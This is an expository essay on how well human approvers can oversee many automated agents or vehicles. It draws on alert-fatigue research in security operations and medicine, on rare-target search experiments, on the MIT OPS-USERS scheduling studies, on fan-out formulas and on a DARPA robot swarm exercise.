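Some centres now let software sort the alerts first. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language-model agents for this work, describes an earlier system that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes the alerts it classifies as harmless and escalates the critical ones. By their developers' measurements, such systems have cut the workload considerably while missing few real threats. But if analysts have been ignoring a class of alert for years, software trained on their decisions will learn to close it, and no person will see that class again.

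*REFINE* (2026) raises another difficulty. An organisation's idea of what deserves attention keeps changing, while the sorting rules in systems like *CORTEX* stay fixed. For example, traffic to an unknown company is suspicious until the client buys that company, as happened to one analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues. *REFINE* also cites research showing that analysts use language models mainly to understand alerts and seldom to make decisions about them.

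### Reminders and drug warnings

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of why doctors ignore alerts. The first is cognitive overload, in which doctors have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what is useful. If so, acceptance should fall as their workload grows, as their patients become more complicated and as more of the alerts are uninformative. The second is desensitization (much the same as habituation), in which case doctors should accept a new alert often at first and less often over time.

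The data came from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. Their computers showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

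The table compares how often clinicians above and below the median on each measure accepted reminders.

| Measure | Median | Acceptance below the median | Acceptance above the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients per year | 790 | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 20.6% | 21.8% |

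After adjusting for the other factors, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. This fall is relative, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and 9.8% at five. Acceptance fell by a further 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

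To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Clinicians' response peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, and later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands of others, so their response may have been blunted before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

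The data therefore favoured overload as the explanation, specifically overload from too many uninformative alerts. Long hours or a large practice did not seem to matter. However, the study compared different clinicians and did not randomly assign them more or fewer reminders. Accepting a reminder also often means doing an extra task during a short visit, so some refusals may reflect a lack of time more than a lack of attention.

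Clinicians elsewhere also tend to override most drug warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the rate at 90%, based on 16 articles.

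It is much less clear whether those overrides are mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share that assessors judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Even in this group, 68% of the overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure, so doctors whose overrides are mostly appropriate can still do a good deal of harm.

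### Long watches and rare targets

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together at work. In Norman Mackworth's classic vigilance test, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and had to report the occasional double-length jump. Their performance had clearly declined after half an hour.

Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, so a brief lapse was enough to miss one, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for breast cancer screening, where the image remains in view and three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Experiments on rare targets are a better guide to work like that than Mackworth's experiments.

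The best-known study of how often people miss rare targets is by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using data from millions of trials in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

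Expertise gives little protection against missing rare cases. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that experts missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when they examined them in a set where cancer was common.

Tiredness alone can't explain results like these. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mixed common and rare targets in a single search, so any general loss of alertness would affect both. People still missed the rare ones more often.

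### Two harmful requests in a thousand

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and never refuses a harmless one. Suppose also that missing one harmful request doesn't affect the chance of missing the other. The table uses the two catch rates from Wolfe's experiment, 93% for common targets and 70% for rare ones.

| | Catch rate 93% | Catch rate 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused, on average | 1.86 | 1.40 |
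| Harmful requests approved, on average | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Chance that at least one gets through | 13.5% | 51% |
| Total requests approved, on average | 998.1 | 998.6 |

The weaker approver is nearly four times as likely to let something harmful through, but the two approve almost the same share of requests, so a manager could not tell them apart by approval rate alone. Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time.

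Real approvers also refuse harmless requests by mistake. If the better approver wrongly refuses 1% of them, it makes ten mistaken refusals for about two correct ones. Colleagues waiting on their agents will complain about the ten, while a harmful approval may go unnoticed for weeks, so most of the pressure on approvers is to say yes.

### Tired or reasonably sceptical

People who ignore alerts may be worn out, or they may have learned that the source is nearly always wrong and discount its alerts about as much as they should. Many studies use "alert fatigue" for both. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

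A sceptical approver can be acting rationally. If two in 1,000 requests are harmful, the odds against any particular request being harmful are 499 to 1. If refusing a harmless request is as bad as approving a harmful one, the approver should refuse only on evidence at least 499 times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. If approving a harmful request is 499 times as bad, the approver should refuse whenever the evidence makes harm even slightly more likely. So it may be sensible to approve requests to rename files with little scrutiny while reading every request to delete a database, even if harm is equally rare in both.

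Ray and colleagues suggest comparing how often clinicians dismiss different kinds of alert to tell whether they are worn out or find some alerts less relevant. Worn-out clinicians should dismiss all kinds at similar rates. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably judging some kinds to be less relevant, though they may be judging badly.

By this test, doctors look selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings based on how a patient's genes affect the breakdown of common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 warnings. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% (912 of 949) when the patient had not. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of decline. The doctors were clearly paying attention, though they may have been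 wrong to treat a patient's earlier use of the drug as reassuring.

Ancker and colleagues' figures on repeated alerts fit this too. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it the first time. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Many clinicians had presumably made up their minds about that patient and saw no reason to reconsider. One doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff don't rely on the hospital's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

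Laboratory evidence is more divided. Across 62 comparisons, Caruso and colleagues found that people demand more evidence when targets are rare, as reasonable discounting predicts. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that lapses of attention play a large role. They had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and after a quarter of the trials asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare.

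Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Dewis and colleagues never told people whether they had answered correctly. Caruso and colleagues found that giving people feedback after every trial makes the shift toward answering "nothing there" considerably larger, probably because people learn on almost every trial that nothing was there. Without feedback, people have less reason to become sceptical, so mind wandering may account for a larger share of the misses.

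Scepticism and tiredness probably both play a part, in proportions that depend on the job. Scepticism seems to explain most of how experienced doctors respond to familiar warnings. The falling catch rate in the Claude Code trial may be due more to tiredness.

### Rest, fewer requests or better ones

Fatigue and scepticism have different remedies. If two people share the 1,000 requests, or one person spreads them over two days, each queue has 500 requests, of which one is harmful on average. The shorter queue should help a tired approver, but it gives a sceptical one no reason to improve, because harmful requests are still as rare as before.

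Suppose instead that a filter closes 800 harmless requests and passes on the other 200, including both harmful ones. The approver has a fifth as much to read, and one request in 100 is harmful instead of one in 500. Both kinds of approver should improve. But if the filter wrongly closes one of the harmful requests, even the most alert approver can't catch more than 50% of them. Ray and colleagues similarly warn that if hospital doctors ignore an important alert because they underrate it, showing it less often may make matters worse, and that explaining the danger more clearly would do more good.

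Sceptical approvers need enough information in each request to tell the cases apart. The analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said they lose respect for alarms that give no reason, and most respect those that combine evidence from several sources. Sorting requests by severity may also help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 97% of the faulty prescriptions it flagged as mandatory, 54% of those it flagged with a warning and 1% of those that produced only a reminder. Part of this difference is presumably due to how hard each level made it for the doctor to carry on.

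Making every alert hard to dismiss is also dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The alert was nearly impossible to override, which delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

Mistakes made in haste are easier to fix. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people searching for rare targets begin to answer faster, and that many of their misses are slips they correct when given the chance. A short delay between approval and action would give an approver the same chance.

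### Drug warnings as conflict checks

Analysts and doctors mostly decide one item at a time, so their catch rates give little direct evidence of how well people judge combined plans. Drug interaction warnings are an exception, because the program checks for conflicts, testing whether two drugs that may each be fine alone could do harm together. A patient on ten drugs has 45 pairs to test, which a computer can do easily but a doctor would find tedious.

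An approver facing 20 requests and 190 pairs would want this kind of help, yet doctors override 80% to 90% of such warnings. If a similar check on agents' requests flagged one pair in ten, the approver would have 19 warnings to read on top of the 20 requests. After a week in which nearly all of them proved harmless, most people would stop reading them closely. A useful check would have to show what the two actions would do together and how bad the result would be. Approvers would soon ignore warnings that showed only that both actions touch the same database.

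Doctors can also draw on decades of pharmacologists' records of which drugs interact. Nobody has a comparable list for the actions of software agents, whose effects depend on how each company has set up its systems. A check that compares actions in pairs would still miss the three server restarts that together take a website down.

Central systems in security centres combine several weak alerts into one stronger alarm, because an attack often leaves small traces in many places. Those alerts concern things that have already happened, and the analyst looks for a single cause that could explain them. An approver instead has to predict the combined result of several proposed actions. But an approver who answers for all the agents at least has every request in the same queue, while the analysts who investigated their own company's new tool were never told about its installation.

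## One operator approving schedules for several unmanned vehicles

Around 2010, researchers at MIT studied a system in which a program combines the tasks of several vehicles into one schedule and a person accepts, rejects or changes the schedule as a whole. Few experiments come as close to one person judging the combined plans of many agents. A drug interaction check, by contrast, compares prescriptions in pairs and warns the doctor about each clash.

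The researchers used a simulation called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). The operator is the approver and oversees four unmanned vehicles: an aeroplane, a helicopter, a boat and an armed aeroplane. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. Clare, Cummings and colleagues report in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that the same displays have also been used to control small real vehicles.

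### How the vehicles share out the tasks

Ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles in 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways, not counting different task orders. Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that the planner produces a schedule for a problem of this size in less than a second. It runs an auction instead of examining every division.

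Each vehicle calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and bids that amount. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, the highest bidder keeps the task, and the losers choose again. The vehicles repeat this until the assignments stop changing. If tracking a suspicious ship would add nine points to the boat's plan and six to the helicopter's, the boat gets the task and the helicopter bids on something else. To divide the tasks, the vehicles need to know each other's bids but not each other's positions or routes.

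As long as the vehicles can communicate, the auction always ends without two of them holding the same task, so the operator never has to look for duplicated work. The vehicles also exchange routes so they avoid one another and don't search the same ground twice.

These protections cover only the conflicts that the designers anticipated. For example, the planner doesn't account for vehicle breakdowns, and a rule can't affect a bid unless someone has built it into the scoring.

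The planner may also neglect distant areas. Each vehicle plans its search only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The operator can correct this by creating a search task in an unvisited part of the map. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%. People helped most by deciding where the vehicles should look, and made no significant difference to tasks that required fast, precise calculation.

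### What the operator sees and can change

The planner keeps searching for better schedules while the vehicles work. When it finds one that scores at least 5% higher than the current schedule, a button flashes green and a sound plays. The operator can press the button at any time to open the schedule comparison screen.

The screen shows three shapes side by side. The grey shape on the left represents the schedule the vehicles are following, and the green shape on the right represents the planner's latest proposal. The blue shape in the middle is a working version that starts as a copy of the proposal. A grid in each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search. Below the grid, a kind of ladder shows what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks have a vehicle assigned.

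To change the proposal, the operator drags an unassigned task into the middle shape. The planner then tries to build a schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the result. The operator can test several changes and compare each result with the other two schedules. With only four vehicles, some tasks may still go undone. The operator finishes by accepting the working schedule or by cancelling, which keeps the current one (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*).

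The operator can't assign a task to a particular vehicle. Accepting a schedule approves a prioritized list of tasks, which the vehicles then divide among themselves. They may later swap tasks without the operator's approval. The operator must always identify each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and must approve each weapon launch separately.

The operator can judge a joint outcome much faster this way than by reading separate requests, because they can see at once if adding one task leaves others without a vehicle. But the designers chose to make the shapes summarise only search area and task coverage. An operator who relies on them could approve a schedule without noticing that it would send three of the four vehicles to refuel at about the same time.

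### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

A planner that can produce a new schedule every second could keep an operator constantly reviewing schedules. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the planner should prompt the operator to review a new one. Prompts arrived every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but operators could also open the screen for comparing schedules at any time.

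Over a 15-minute mission, an operator prompted every 30 seconds receives about 30 prompts, and one prompted every 120 seconds receives about seven. If the operator needs 15 seconds to compare two schedules, answering every prompt takes half of their time at 30-second intervals, a third at 45 seconds and an eighth at 120 seconds.

The experimenters measured workload as the share of the mission that the operator spent busy. Rapid replanning raised workload, and the vehicles as a group then performed worse.

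A later simulation, in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), includes an operator who notices poor results and creates more search tasks to improve them. This helps at moderate workloads. Once the operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, each extra task begins to help less, and at around 80% in one run, working harder made the results worse. Those thresholds come from a model fitted to earlier experiments, so they shouldn't be read as limits for approvers in general. The same pattern is still plausible for someone supervising coding agents when work is going badly.

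Many of the operators in the 2010 experiment didn't follow the prompts. At least a third ignored the preset intervals, and about 35% said they were frustrated with the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Operators who cooperated with it, whom Clare calls "Consenters", performed significantly better and had less work.

Cummings and colleagues attribute the difference to how the other operators behaved. Those operators ignored the planner's prompts to consider a new schedule and then imposed rapid changes of their own, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. A vehicle that changes destination halfway has presumably wasted part of the trip. An operator who looks for a better schedule before the planner has found one is also unlikely to find one.

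### Why agreeing with the planner may not be safe

The successful operators in this experiment were the ones who "consented", meaning they opened the comparison screen when prompted. In these studies, replanning includes every such comparison, even if the operator then rejects the new schedule. This is part of the reason the results don't support advising approvers to trust a good planner and say yes.

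The experiment also measured how well the vehicles carried out the mission on average, rather than the operator's catch rate. On such an average, an operator who approves plans carelessly can score higher than a careful one. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 97 each gain five points and three each lose 50. An operator who accepts everything scores 485 − 150 = 335 points. A cautious operator who refuses all three bad proposals, but also half of the good ones, scores about 243. The cautious operator would score higher only if each bad proposal lost more than about 81 points.

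The operators also decided for themselves whether to cooperate, so the Consenters may have been better at the job for other reasons. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more and to perform better. They may simply have been quicker at using a mouse and reading a busy screen.

In a 2013 thesis, however, Clare found that people who often play video games are prone to trust the planner too much. In a new experiment, Clare primed some of these gamers to trust it less and others to trust it more. The vehicles performed 10% better under the gamers primed to trust it less. Clare says too little trust can also do harm, because a distrustful operator may spend too much time adjusting schedules. An approver who neither meddles constantly nor accepts everything should do best, but it is hard to write instructions for striking that balance.

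### Letting operators set the interval

If some operators ignore prompts that come too often, the obvious remedy is to let them choose the interval. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial that could set the interval anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 participants completed three 15-minute missions, one starting with the dial at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120, in varying order. Participants changed the setting in 54 of the 87 missions.

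| Starting interval | Average interval during the mission | Median | Operators who never changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The averages leave out ten missions in which the operator turned off the prompts at some point. Operators tended to lengthen the short intervals and shorten the long one, but they stayed near the starting values. This is clearest in the medians, which equal the starting value for both of the shorter intervals. Many people will probably keep the default setting of a tool that asks for approval.

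The prompts had less influence on what operators did. Operators opened the comparison screen about as often whichever interval they started with, and the share of time they were busy didn't differ significantly either. Shorter intervals had meant more work in the earlier experiment, where the intervals were fixed, but with the dial operators could even out their own workload.

Performance still depended on the starting interval. Missions that began with a 30-second interval had the fewest targets found and the least time spent tracking them, while those that began with a 45-second interval had the most hostile targets destroyed. Clare and colleagues take this to confirm that rapid prompting is harmful.

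Their data make that hard to explain, because operators who started at 30 seconds replanned no more often and were no busier. The average interval an operator set also did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Perhaps the early interruptions took up attention in a way that busy time doesn't measure. The missions also used different scenarios, described only as similar in difficulty, so if each starting interval always went with the same scenario, a difference in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

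There may be no single best rate of replanning. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, also let operators adjust the prompts and found that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but poorer tracking. How often an operator should review schedules then depends on whether destroying targets or tracking matters more at the time.

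### Changing the planner's goals

The complaint about priorities also suggested letting operators change how the planner weights different goals. A planner can compare schedules only by a formula that uses these weights, and in the 2010 experiment the designers had fixed the formula in advance. In Clare and colleagues' study of the planner's goals, some operators could change the weights during the mission.

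The operators could choose among five goals: covering new area, carrying out the search tasks they had created, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A chosen goal got a weight of 1, and the others got 0.05. However, destroying hostile targets got a weight of zero unless the operator chose it, so that the planner would never schedule an attack without being asked.

Thirty people took part, ten with each of three versions of the comparison screen. The fixed version offered no choice of goals, the single-goal version let the operator choose one of the five goals at a time, and the multiple-goal version allowed any combination. Each person completed two 20-minute missions. The instructions stayed the same throughout one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, starting with "Do not destroy any hostiles" and ending with an order to destroy them all.

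The three groups performed about equally well in area searched, targets found and tracked, and hostile targets destroyed. The share of time they spent busy didn't differ significantly either. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Operators with the multiple-goal screen seemed to understand the situation better. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than those with the single-goal screen, and their advantage over those with the fixed planner fell just short of statistical significance. Operators who could change the goals, on either screen, were better at updating the labels of unidentified targets when messages revealed whether they were friendly or hostile. At some points in the mission with changing instructions, these operators also replied faster to messages, which suggests that they had attention to spare.

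The multiple-goal group rated its own performance and confidence highest, although it hadn't performed measurably better. Clare and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in an earlier study by Forest and others, in which six people planned routes for several drones. The participants preferred the screen that gave them the most control over the planner's formula, but they made their best plans, judged by the goals in their instructions, on a screen that gave them none. Some weighed risks that their instructions didn't mention, so the score may have undervalued their plans. Even so, an approver's confidence is a poor measure of how well an approval tool works.

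The single-goal screen helped operators pursue one thing at a time. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing instructions, when the priority was to find new targets, they found more of them than either of the other groups. They also had to change the goal an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12.4 times in the multiple-goal group.

Three of the ten operators in this group destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when their instructions forbade it. None of the 20 operators in the other two groups did. If the screens had made no difference, all three would have been in this group only about 3% of the time. This suggests that the screens may have mattered, but the evidence comes from only three people, and the researchers could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or poor design was to blame.

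These were failures of approval, because the planner scheduled attacks only if the operator had chosen destruction as the goal, and every launch then needed the operator's separate permission. Each operator who broke the rules had apparently made two decisions against an instruction texted to them a few minutes earlier. Requiring a second approval didn't prevent the mistake, perhaps because they had forgotten the rule that applied to both decisions. A reminder of the current rules beside the launch button might have helped more than a third confirmation.

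Frequent instructions seemed to help. The three groups together found 11% more targets in the mission where the orders changed every five minutes. Clare and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new orders gave better guidance or just reminded people of their task. Target locations also differed slightly between missions.

The planner was still hard to understand when operators could control its goals. One person with the multiple-goal screen wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Participants had learned the system in about 45 minutes and knew little about how the auction worked. They trusted the planner less when a schedule looked illogical, even if the schedule was good. The same problem arises with larger teams of vehicles, and some designers avoid it by offering commanders ready-made tactics instead of a formula to adjust.

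### How many vehicles one person can serve

OPS-USERS had four vehicles, and the obvious question for anyone paying the operators is whether it could have had ten. The number of vehicles that one person can keep working at once is the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in 2003:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

NT is the neglect time, how long a vehicle can work usefully without attention. IT is the interaction time, how long the operator needs to set it going again. If a vehicle can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on one vehicle, then a minute on each of nine others, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

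This leaves no room for delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to recall what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. With one minute of waiting, the fan-out is 9/(1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5, so the operator can manage five vehicles instead of ten. In their simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that allowing for waiting cut the predicted number of vehicles an operator could manage by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a vehicle needed help.

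Both formulas assume that the operator serves vehicles one at a time. Neither accounts for how the vehicles affect one another, so they give the same answer whether ten drones survey ten separate farms or share one landing pad. They also assume that requests are spread out in time, which fails when one event stops many vehicles at once, as a San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's driverless taxis. An operator who approves every request after a glance has a very short interaction time, so the formulas produce a very high fan-out.

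Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, look for sets of measurements that would capture more of a human-robot team, including the limits of its members. A rough calculation shows how much difference the judging of interactions could make. Suppose the operator still needs one minute for each vehicle's request, but must also spend 30 seconds checking it against the plan of each other vehicle. With N vehicles, the interaction time becomes 1 + 0.5(N − 1) minutes. Putting this into the original formula and writing m for N − 1 gives:

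m × (1 + 0.5m) = 9

The solution is m ≈ 3.4, so the operator can manage four vehicles instead of ten. Adding the minute of waiting brings the number down to three.

Letting vehicles work alone for longer raises the fan-out less than the original formula predicts. If each could work alone for 90 minutes instead of nine, the formula would give a fan-out of 91 instead of 10. With the checks included, the fan-out would rise only from four to 13, because each added vehicle increases the checking that all the others need. This is the argument for having a program, such as the auction in OPS-USERS, compare the plans, so that the operator can spend the time on risks the program cannot score.

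### Explaining a recommended plan

An operator can catch a software planner's mistake only by knowing something the planner did not take into account. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested whether explanations help operators do this. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission the planner offered two plans and recommended one. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of information from outside the planner, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report.

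Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed the plans. The middle level added the program's reasons for its recommendation, and the highest also included the outcomes the program predicted and how uncertain they were.

With fuller explanations, participants became better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. A general increase in trust or distrust would have improved only one of the two. Participants also trusted the program more. Their workload and response times didn't increase, although earlier research had found that extra explanation takes time and effort.

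Mercado and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions separately, so their results are more direct evidence about approval than the OPS-USERS experiments. An explanation can help even when the program's conclusion is wrong. If the program recommends a boat because it would arrive first, an operator who has just read that the harbour is closed can see which assumption has failed. The more informative prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested helped in a similar way.

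Mistakes were easier to catch in this test than in real approval work, because only 62.5% of the recommendations were right. Participants had good reason to check each one, and they met a wrong plan every few minutes. An approver whose agents are right 99% of the time sees far fewer mistakes and, as the research on rare targets suggests, will probably miss a larger share of them. Participants also chose between two complete plans for each mission, so they didn't have to work out whether plans that were acceptable separately would be acceptable together.

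## One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

The operators in the MIT experiments approved schedules for four simulated vehicles. In November 2021, at the US Army's Fort Campbell, one person at a time directed a swarm of roughly 100 flying and ground robots, most of them real. This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA.

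Two teams took part. Adams, Hamell and Walker belonged to one of them and report on it in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Their team's robots were small drones and ground rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, intelligence and a high-value target. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

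### Choosing a tactic instead of a robot

The commander worked in a closed room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that displayed the town like a model on a table. To have a building searched, the commander pointed at it and chose a tactic called Surveil. A central program, the dispatcher, then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, though the commander could also name particular robots. Each robot planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one.

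The dispatcher resolved conflicts between assignments for some tactics, while for others the robots shared their positions and avoided each other. A blocked robot first tried to find its own way out. If it stayed stuck, the commander could issue a Nudge, which made a drone climb before it planned a new route.

The team wrote mission plans for larger operations in advance. A typical plan had three phases: gather intelligence, locate the high-value target and secure it. Some tactics began automatically when earlier ones finished, while others waited for the commander to press a virtual button. One press could send out dozens of robots, much like approving a batch of requests. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

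Ready-made tactics leave the commander far fewer options to choose among. Picking five drones by hand from the 81 available on 16 November would have meant choosing among about 25.6 million possible groups, but with the dispatcher it took one command. That day's opening plan contained eight tactics for 91 robots. If every robot could have joined any of the eight, there would have been 8^91 possible assignments, or about 10^82. The next day's plan had three buttons, one each for the west, east and centre of the town. The commander could press any of eight combinations of buttons, including none, and could press all three in six different sequences.

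The planners and the dispatcher made the other choices, so the joint outcome depended on what the planners had tested and which rules the dispatcher followed. The planning tool was linked to a simulator, so the team could test and revise a plan before any robot moved. They could also use it to check larger swarms for congestion. To reduce the risk of mid-air collisions near the launch area, the planners kept the opening searches in separate regions, each with its own button. Sorting approval requests into unrelated groups follows the same idea.

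Rehearsal did not prevent every jam, and a large launch typically left many robots blocked. The commander had no real way to amend a plan during the mission and had to respond to new threats by issuing extra tactics, which the team had presumably not rehearsed together with the plan.

### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Adams and colleagues collected workload data on two commanders over twelve shifts. They divided workload into five parts: thinking, speaking, listening, looking and physical effort. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Neural networks turned these measurements into estimates of each part, which the researchers combined every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100:

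workload = 100 × (measured parts + typical values for missing parts) / 70.4

The 70.4 is the highest value in the model used for scaling. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload score was always missing. The researchers substituted an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Because that value never changed, the score couldn't reflect a sudden increase in how much the commander had to watch. The estimate of physical effort could be too high, because stress also raises heart and breathing rates. At the start of the 16 November shift, that estimate was 61, while the commander's own rating was 18. The overload figures could therefore be too low or too high.

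Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2% because they divided 377 by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of by the total. At five seconds each, the overload estimates add up to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours.

The paper also states that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both statements are true because the crossings were numerous but usually brief. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. More than half of all the overload estimates came from two shifts under the same commander.

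| Shift | Robots available | Estimates in overload | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 25 of 1,123 | 2.2% |
| 16 November | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 118 real at first, later up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

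The highest share of overload came from a shift with only 26 simulated robots. The shift with the largest swarm had no overload, but two commanders shared it and the researchers measured only one of them. The shifts differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of swarm size, but the number of robots was clearly not the main cause of overload.

### What overloaded the commanders

Both commanders complained about having to choose individual robots. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone". The other felt "red lined" when the dispatcher's choices could not be trusted. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated robots, the dispatcher accounted for cameras and distances but not for whether a robot was real, which mattered most at that moment. The second commander therefore had to do the dispatcher's job and pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real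 one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

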